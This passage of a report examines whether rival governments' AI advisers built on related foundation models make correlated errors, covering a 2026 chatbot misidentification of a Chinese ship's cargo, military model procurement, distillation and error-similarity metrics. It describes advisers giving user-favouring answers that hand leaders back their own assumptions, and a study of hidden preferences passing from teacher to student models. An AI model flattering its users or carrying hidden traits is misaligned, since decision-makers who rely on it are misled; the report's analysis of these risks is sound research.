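# Correlated errors when rival states consult similar foundation models

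## What does it mean for rival governments' AI advisers to make the same mistake?

Governments have begun to consult language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they analyse intelligence and plan military operations. These are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. An AI adviser is such a model together with the instructions, data and tools that a government gives it. Developers draw on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so rival governments may end up with similar advisers. These advisers could then make correlated errors, meaning that they would err together more often than if their errors were independent. Computer scientists study such errors, and political scientists have long studied how misjudgement leads to war, but very little writing connects the two subjects.

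### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how far one AI adviser's error can spread inside a government. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with a chatbot's false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

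Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. The second use of AI added no analysis, but it may have done as much harm as the first, because military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable.

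CNN relied on four people familiar with the incident. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of them described the boarding party, while others confirmed the aircraft. Nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or which model the analyst used. One source said that the report "almost started a war". Perfil is rightly more careful, because nothing public shows whether a boarding would have led to a clash. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, though that may matter less than it seems. A former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*. If so, a government's own adviser can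 have the same flaws as a commercial model that much of the world uses.

Only one side made an error in the 2026 incident. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a Chinese AI adviser was involved, and Chinese officials could presumably have found out what a Chinese ship was carrying. An older near-miss also involved an error on only one side. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, recounts how the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear attack in 1983. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Oko used no machine learning, but in both 1983 and 2026, people on the side with the error caught it because they did not treat the machine's output as final. The same article warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system so much that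 they stop looking for its errors.

No source reports a matching mistake by a Chinese AI adviser, so the two cases here are hypothetical. In the first, a Chinese adviser also reads the manifest as a list of weapons components. Beijing might then have taken the ship for a smuggler and let the Americans board it, and the two errors together would have caused less trouble than the American error alone. In the second case, the mistakes concern intentions. The American adviser wrongly predicts that China will let the ship go without a fight, and the Chinese adviser wrongly predicts that the American aircraft will turn back. Each government then has a reason to press on. People would ordinarily say that the advisers made "the same mistake" in both cases, but the outcomes are very different, and the explanation starts with how the advisers come to err.

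### How developers build a foundation model

The first stage is broad training. A developer gathers an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, news and computer code, and has the model predict each next piece of text from what came before. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions a little better. The model learns grammar, common ways of reasoning, and facts, including facts about armies and wars, but it also learns the text's errors. The training data does not cover events after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

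Two models can resemble each other even if their developers never speak. If most published writing about a country's air force repeats an inflated estimate, two models trained on that writing may both reproduce it. The resemblance can be much closer when one developer starts from another's finished parameters, which is easy with open-weight models because anyone can download and modify their parameters. The new model begins with everything the old one learned, including its mistakes, although later training can remove some of those mistakes.

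The next stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour, values and style. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards it for answers that human raters, or other models, prefer. This affects how readily the model expresses doubt, how cautiously it treats the use of force and how far it goes along with the person asking. Developers who follow similar guidelines can produce models with similar habits. They can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation and passes on habits and errors without copying any weights. A model's lineage is its descent from other models by any of these routes, whether through copied weights, further training or training on another model's outputs.

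The government adds the last layer when it deploys the model: instructions, documents, and tools such as a search engine or a database. Two rivals should differ most here, since each has its own secret files and asks its own questions. But they also share some material, such as commercial satellite images and news reports, and errors in it could reach both. In the ship story, for example, CNN described the false report as being about components of a nuclear weapons programme, while the headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* described it as being about "nuclear arms on board". Two advisers that searched the web for the incident could both pick up the headline's version, even if their developers had trained them differently.

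Nobody outside the US government knows at which stage the ship error arose. The model may have learned something false about what a listed material is for, it may have misread an intercepted message, or the analyst's question may have steered it. A rival's model could make the same mistake if the error was learned from public text, but probably not if it depended on misreading one classified intercept.

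### Agreeing, erring together and erring the same way

Two advisers may give the same answer because it is true, as when both correctly report that the tanks near a border are there for a scheduled exercise. They may also both be wrong, but in different directions. If State A has 100 missiles ready to fire, one adviser might estimate 60 and the other 150. If both estimate 60, they are wrong in the same direction.

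People who compare models easily mix these up, and some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose that two advisers each estimate 100 quantities, that an estimate can come out right, too high or too low, and that each adviser is wrong 20 times. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about

0.20 × 0.20 × 100 = 4 questions.

Suppose two rival governments' AI advisers answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4 questions. If they are both wrong on 12, their errors are correlated. Knowing that the first adviser has erred then raises the chance that the second has erred from 20% to 60% (12 out of 20). The usual correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for advisers that always fail together, is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5. This coefficient doesn't measure whether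 the advisers err in the same direction. Of the 12 joint failures, perhaps 9 lean the same way and 3 lean opposite ways. The advisers' overall rate of agreement is an even poorer guide to shared mistakes, because they are both right on 72 of the 81 questions on which they agree.

A shared error is a mistake that both advisers make in the same direction about the same fact. A user-favouring error is a mistake that leans towards whichever side is asking, so one model misleads two rivals in opposite directions. Suppose states A and B are considering war and each has an even chance of winning. If both advisers put A's chance at 70%, they make a shared error. A is too optimistic and B too pessimistic, but the two governments agree on the odds. If A's adviser gives A a 70% chance while B's adviser gives B a 70% chance, the error is user-favouring. The two figures add up to 140%, so at least one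 government will not get the victory it expects.

In the user-favouring case, both governments read the same sentence, "you will probably win". The two answers contradict each other about A's chance of winning, which one adviser puts at 70% and the other in effect at 30%. The imagined predictions about the ship work in the same way. If both rivals read "The other side will back down", they form contrary expectations about who will yield. Two governments could therefore consult the same model and still make opposite errors, so a common model makes shared errors possible but does not guarantee them.

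AI advisers may make errors that lean towards the user's existing views. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". She is writing about a single president's adviser, so applying her point to two rivals is an inference, though a short one. If rival leaders start from opposed assumptions and their advisers reinforce them, the leaders will end up further from a common view than the evidence warrants.

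Agencies within a single government could also share errors. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article whose author expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same foundation models. Their assessments could then agree because they come from the same material, and officials could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The article calls this "synthetic consensus". Scholars use the broader term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar algorithms.

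Rival governments are only partly comparable to agencies of one state. Those agencies read each other's assessments and may count agreement as support. Adversaries seldom see each other's assessments, so a shared error would have to cause harm through what each side does. If an undersea cable breaks by accident and the advisers to two rival governments both conclude it was sabotage, each government knows it did not cut the cable and suspects the other. Each sends ships to guard its other cables, and the rival sees those ships as preparation for the next attack. The shared error sets the two governments against each other. A shared view of events therefore does not guarantee calm, and the effect of a shared error depends largely on which fact the advisers get wrong.

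### What staffs use language models for

Most of the detailed public evidence is American. US interest predates the current systems. Fortune (2024) described an early project on unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which analysis with AI far outdid human analysis alone. Large-scale access is recent. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, the advertised uses of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its personnel, include research, formatting documents and analysing video or imagery. TechRadar reports the department's own count of more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts within five months. That is between about 8 and 75 prompts per person, so the average user uses the platform only occasionally.

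The tasks that bear on a crisis fall roughly into these groups:

- Summarising: condensing more reports, intercepts and images than a staff can read. A summary that drops a caveat can mislead as badly as a false statement.
- Assessing: saying what the material means, as the chatbot did with the ship's manifest.
- Drafting options: the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes programmes for operational planning, and a person familiar with military policy told CNN that the use of AI in choosing targets is growing.
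- Wargaming: military schools and research institutes have language models play a rival government, or members of its staff, in simulated conflicts.

The officials who spoke to CNN said that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no common rules for how staff must verify AI output before acting on it. The variety of tools probably makes it less likely that a whole government repeats one model's error, but without such rules any one error is more likely to get through.

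There is much less evidence that leaders themselves consult AI advisers in a crisis. The best-known account concerns Donald Trump and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) relays TIME's report that, according to an official who was present, Trump spent hours questioning Grok in December 2025. He asked, among other things, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, and some Venezuelans did celebrate. Officials said that Trump came away impressed.

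This is one anonymous account of one meeting, and it does not show that the answer influenced the decision. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?* points out that the military had reportedly been preparing the operation for much longer. Two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump on 28 October 2026 demanding that he preserve his exchanges with chatbots, and cited the ship error among their reasons. The AFP report on their letter, reproduced in Hohmann's *Trump and AI*, adds that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The episode is also not an example of an AI error, since the forecast seems to have been at least partly right. If anything, it suggests how a leader might come to trust such a system and be slower to doubt it next time.

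There is even less public evidence on nuclear weapons. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the integration of AI into nuclear systems is at too early a stage for any empirical assessment of its effects.

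## Do rival governments use related models?

The United States and China, the rivals with the fullest public record, do not seem to use the same models. The American military buys from American companies, and Chinese military units mostly ask for Chinese models. The two countries' models are probably still related, because Chinese developers have built on American models and developers in both countries train on much of the same web text. There is little evidence about most other rivals.

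### The Pentagon's suppliers

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a single model family, Google's Gemini. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, by which time more than 1.7 million people had used the platform. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service, that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Consulting three models is much better than consulting one only if they make different mistakes.

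Most work on the platform has little to do with crises. In June 2026 The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported on a talk by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and described the tasks as mostly administrative. The article also listed ChatGPT and Grok as already available, more than two months before the launch. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had announced the addition on 9 February, so an official announcement can precede actual use by half a year.

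The same caution applies to the classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed to supply them: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported on 1 May that the Pentagon had given no date for making the models available, and that some of the companies were still finalising the details. Michael said that the department wanted both open-source and proprietary suppliers to avoid depending on any one partner. If staffs spread their work across suppliers, an error peculiar to one company's models will reach fewer staffs. Outsiders can't tell whether they do. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the department has released no meaningful information about how it uses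 these tools.

The strongest evidence of a language model in wartime use concerns Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The software company Palantir put Claude into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, sensor readings and other data on one screen for commanders. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick out top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

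Those officials were talking about Maven, and the evidence for Claude's part in it is weaker. A Washington Post report, reprinted in The News as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), tied the model to a campaign that struck 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. For Maven's role, the Post cited three people familiar with the system, in a passage quoted in OODAloop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the military used Claude in the attack, according to Angelo's *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (2026). The Soufan Center (2026) called its use "highly likely", but inferred this only from how Palantir's software works. The two newspapers' reports make it probable that Claude was used in the campaign, but it is much less clear how far commanders relied on its output.

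By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute. The department wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A California judge threw out one designation in August as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

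Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department of War had given itself until 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic. It also says the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Mistakes from training also remain in every copy of the model, wherever it runs.

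The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" (relayed in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Claude, the model with the best-documented war record, may therefore no longer advise American commanders in war. His wording does not rule out other uses, and in May Breaking Defense had mentioned reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, another Anthropic model, despite the ban.

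### What Chinese military units ask for

Much of the evidence on China comes from procurement notices issued by units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the previous three years and reported requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and the speech-technology company iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit requested a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Much of this is the kind of routine staff work that Americans do on GenAI.mil.

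*China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes requests for systems that would use public information to support strategic decisions. These come closest to an AI adviser for a government in a crisis, though a decision-support system doesn't have to include a language model.

Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that referred to Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents within six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all of those, according to its text in BusinessWorld. The sample is small, since the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, but if it is representative, the PLA depends more heavily on one model family than the Pentagon does.

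Some evidence suggests that the work has gone beyond tenders. Cheung and Lau report that private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, and that a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute said his team was using the model. They also cite Chinese military researchers who complained of unstable output from one DeepSeek model, including over-aggressive target assignments. They still call adoption "nascent". The Pentagon's report on the Chinese military, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), describes arrangements through which the PLA can draw on recent commercial AI. It lists answering military decision-makers' questions as one use of language models.

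Tenders and contracts can show that a unit wanted a system and that a company agreed to build it, but not that a commander has acted on its advice. McFaul and Bresnick say public documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. Counting notices could overstate adoption, since units may drop projects, or understate it, since the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive systems off a public portal.

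Chinese military researchers had earlier worked with an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a military chatbot described in a Chinese paper that June. Some of the researchers behind it belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta said that this use was unauthorised. Meta had trained Llama on more than a trillion words and word fragments, so nearly everything ChatBIT had learned about the world came from Meta's training. The paper described an experiment, and no public evidence showed that Chinese forces relied on the result. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes such work as part of a wider ambition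 among PLA experts to use large models to support battlefield command.

### Russia and American allies

Evidence about Russian advisers is much weaker. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware that sent requests to Qwen 2.5 and ran the commands the model returned. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Russian civilian developers also build on Qwen, as T-Bank did with its T-pro model. These cases show that Russian organisations can easily get hold of a Chinese open-weight model, but not that Russian generals or diplomats consult Qwen.

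Several American allies, but not all, have turned to American suppliers. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had used OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. The following month, the Guardian described a separate language model that Israel's signals intelligence unit was building from intercepted Arabic conversations. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral in January 2026. Britain's defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025, but that doesn't show which language model the software uses. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine among the countries whose militaries have used AI to modernise targeting, but AI used for targeting includes far more than language models.

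The clearest Japanese and South Korean examples are civilian. In 2025 the Japanese company ABEJA adapted the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 for Japanese under a government-backed programme. In January 2026 a dispute broke out in South Korea because Naver, a contestant in the government's competition for a national model, had used the image-processing part of a Qwen model. Both governments regard China as a security concern but have supported developers who used Chinese components.

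| Country | System | Underlying model | Kind of evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GenAI.mil | Gemini, then also ChatGPT and Grok | Official statement | December 2025; August 2026 |
| United States | Classified networks | Models from several of eight suppliers | Official statement of agreements | May 2026 |
| United States | Maven in the Iran war | Claude | Press report | March 2026 |
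| United States | National Security Agency | Mythos | Press report | May 2026 |
| China | Translation, question answering and flight-path analysis | DeepSeek | Procurement notice | August 2025 |
| China | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Procurement notice | May 2025 |
| China | ChatBIT | Llama | Research paper | June 2024 |
| Russia | LAMEHUG malware | Qwen 2.5 | Official statement by Ukraine | July 2025 |
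| Israel | Military use of Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI models | Press report | February 2025 |
| France | Armed forces framework agreement | Mistral models | Official statement | January 2026 |
| Britain | Palantir partnership | Not stated | Official statement | September 2025 |
| Japan | ABEJA's Japanese model (civilian) | Qwen 2.5 | Official statement by the developer | 2025 |
| South Korea | Naver's entry for a national model (civilian) | Naver's own, with a Qwen component | Press report | January 2026 |

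The entries here include classified systems only if someone announced or leaked them. The former official who spoke to CNN after the ship incident said that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If that is right, the American entries may still be a fair guide to the classified systems that are missing. No comparable account is available for China or Russia.

### Reuse of open weights

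Further training of a downloaded model is the most direct way to produce related models, because the new model inherits the old one's mistakes along with its parameters. An organisation can train the model on its own documents and run it on its own computers without the original developer knowing. If a military adds 100,000 documents about its own procedures, what the model had already learned about a foreign country's economy will probably not change.

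Chinese developers now supply many of the models that others build on. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable". Most derivatives have nothing to do with governments, but the number shows that many organisations could be using models with a common ancestor without ever dealing with one another.

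A model's brand may not reveal which model it was built on. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen advanced American chips to support research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's best-known 70B model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own R1 model. If the laboratory meant that one, which is an inference from the name, it wanted the chips for research with a Chinese-branded model built directly on an American one.

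American companies also build on Chinese models. In 2025 Nvidia, one of the eight suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks, released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a set of models it made by training Qwen 2.5 on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. There is no public sign that the Pentagon uses these models. But when the department promises tools from the "American technology stack", it is describing the companies that sell them, and some of the tools could still be built on Chinese models.

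Rivals can also share software other than the models themselves. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a personal newsletter, reports that DataExa, a supplier to the PLA, launched MilClaw, a military version of OpenClaw, in March 2026. OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. Two advisers built on the same program might mishandle a search or a document in the same way even if they use unrelated models.

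### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends a large set of questions to a stronger model, the teacher. The developer keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. This requires only the teacher's answers, so it works on models whose parameters the owner keeps secret, as Elbaum (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*.

In 2023, Stanford researchers showed that one model could be trained on another's output for less than $600. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained a small Llama model on them. (Elbaum mistakenly presents Llama as the teacher.) The resulting model, Alpaca, derived from two American models. Its parameters came from Meta's, and much of its way of answering came from OpenAI's.

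In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models and was disguising its access. The committee had concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation.

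Anthropic's numbers come from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and both American companies compete with those they accuse. DeepSeek responded to an earlier form of the charge in September 2025, in material published with its paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. McFaul and Bresnick say only that Chinese developers "reportedly" distilled American models.

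These figures are weaker evidence about military advisers than their size suggests. DeepSeek, the model family that Chinese units request most, accounts for about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. But that is still 150,000 exchanges, nearly three times the number of examples used to train Alpaca, so the effect may not be small. Anthropic said that the three companies mainly sought skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. A student model trained on solutions to coding problems will learn little from them about how Washington or Beijing would respond to a blockade. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

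What a student model inherits depends largely on what the developer asked the teacher. If the teacher gives a wrong range for a missile and the developer keeps that answer, the student may learn it. If nobody asks about missiles, the student has no obvious way to pick up that mistake. Style transfers more easily than knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that students trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style much better than its factual accuracy. If this holds for current models, distillation could leave two rivals' advisers sounding equally confident while getting different facts wrong.

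A model trained on another model's output can also inherit preferences that the output never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference, such as for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the preference too, but generally not when the two models came from different base models. A Chinese model trained from scratch would therefore be unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden preferences from answers about code, though a model that shared its teacher's starting parameters might.

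### Overlapping training data

Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. The companies' technical papers show that OpenAI used this collection for GPT-3, Meta for the first Llama, and DeepSeek for its first general language model. Leading developers have since published much less about their data, so outsiders cannot measure how much training data current models share. The overlap is probably substantial, because developers draw on the same public web.

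The training sets differ because each developer filters pages by its own rules and adds books, code and other collections. Chinese developers also have reason to include more Chinese text. The overlap should therefore matter more for some facts than for others. An error repeated on hundreds of English-language pages will probably reach models from both countries, while one confined to a few Chinese forums may reach only the Chinese model.

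Text written by language models increases the overlap. Someone publishes a chatbot's answer on a web page, a crawler copies the page, and another company trains on it. DeepSeek said that OpenAI's output had entered its data this way. This is a kind of accidental distillation, and it makes a model's ancestry hard to establish from behaviour alone. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have deliberately trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, or V3 might have learned the name from web pages that contained them.

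People can also put false text on the web deliberately. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA is probably worried about foreign counterintelligence services using AI to produce convincing fakes that mislead Chinese analysts. A fake on a public page could also end up in American training data, and a model advising the country that planted it might later repeat it.

### Which rivals probably share ancestors

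American and Chinese models have almost certainly trained on some of the same web text, though nobody knows how much of it concerns military matters. On the available evidence, Chinese developers have probably distilled American models, but the size of the effect on DeepSeek is disputed. Chinese military researchers built at least one model, ChatBIT, directly from an American model's open weights, and this practice may have continued under DeepSeek's name. The two countries' models are therefore related but not identical. How often they make the same errors has to be measured, and national instructions and censorship can make their answers differ.

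The documented connection between Russian models and those of NATO countries is weaker. Any Russian model trained on the open web will share some training data with Western ones, and Russian models built on Qwen also inherit whatever Alibaba took from the web or from other models. Japanese and South Korean defence models could be more closely related to Chinese ones than the countries' alliances would suggest, but only if Chinese components move from civilian models into defence work. The examples above do not show this happening.

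The most closely related models may be those used by smaller rival states that have no leading AI developer of their own. Each state could download the same release of Qwen, train it on its own military documents and run it on a closed network. Both models would then have started from identical parameters, making them more closely related than any models that Washington and Beijing are publicly known to use. Neither government could easily discover that the other had started from the same release.

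## How often do different language models make the same errors?

Researchers study this by giving many models the same test questions and comparing their mistakes. Counting how often two models agree doesn't measure how often they make the same errors, because it includes the questions both get right. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same, so the models agree on 68% of the questions even though their errors are unrelated. If each model were right 95% of the time, with errors still independent, they would agree on more than 90%.

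### Measures of shared error

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong on the same question. Two models that were both wrong on only 10 questions out of 10,000 would score 100% if their wrong answers matched on all 10.

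Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the agreement between two models with what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues compare how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracies would. A pair that agrees only as often as expected scores 0, and the maximum score is 1. An older measure, error consistency, uses the same formula but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, while Goel and colleagues count different wrong answers as disagreement. They also use the probability that each model assigns to each option, which distinguishes a model that barely prefers an answer from one that is almost certain of it.

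Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took the questions that at least one of a pair of models got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance using the answers of the other models in their study. If most models choose the same tempting wrong answer, the fact that two more also choose it is weak evidence of a special connection between those two.

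The invented advisers from the start of the report show how much the choice of measure matters. Each made 20 errors in 100 estimates. Twelve of those errors were on the same estimates, and 9 of the 12 were in the same direction. The last row of the table assumes that other models split evenly between the two possible wrong answers, too high and too low.

| Measure | This pair | Independent errors |
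|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 81% | 66% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 75% | 50% |
| Chance-adjusted similarity (Goel and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong | 32% | 6% |
| The same, corrected for chance (Tieman and Markou) | 0.28 | 0 |

All five results are based on the same 100 answers. A figure of 0.28 in one study and 75% in another may therefore reflect the same degree of similarity.

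### Results on multiple-choice tests

In the largest count of shared errors, Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a set of evaluations run at Stanford. HELM's questions offered four options, so when two models were both wrong, they would have picked the same wrong answer 33% of the time if they had chosen at random. They did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offered ten options, the rate was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM, gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

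On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models' errors matched by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also matched more often. By the paper's estimates, two HELM models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones, while sharing a developer added only about 2 points. Buying from different companies may therefore not keep rivals' errors apart, since both governments presumably want the most accurate models they can get.

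In one unusual case on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Independently built models are very unlikely to match so closely, so these two seem likely to share a common ancestor, though this is an inference. If they do, comparing errors can reveal relationships between models that their developers haven't disclosed.

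A smaller test in the same paper is a little closer to intelligence work, which seldom offers four options to choose from, because it asked the models for a judgement. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of a human. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. That figure probably overstates the shared error, since one odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

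Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, to keep distillation and further training from distorting the result. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training may contribute to it.

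Newer studies have found mixed results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were also less accurate, and the experiment did not identify why the correlation was lower.

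*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks. The weaker leading models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The number of tasks is small, but the result shows that higher accuracy doesn't always make models' errors more alike.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

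Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong answers as equally tempting. This can make unrelated models look connected. Suppose the two invented advisers never miss 60 easy questions out of the 100, and each independently gets the other 40 wrong half the time. Each adviser still makes 20 errors, but both are wrong on about 10 questions (0.5 × 0.5 × 40), while a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts 4. Difficulty alone could then explain most of the 12 joint errors in the example.

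Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the same two collections of questions, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct response = Φ(a × ability + d)

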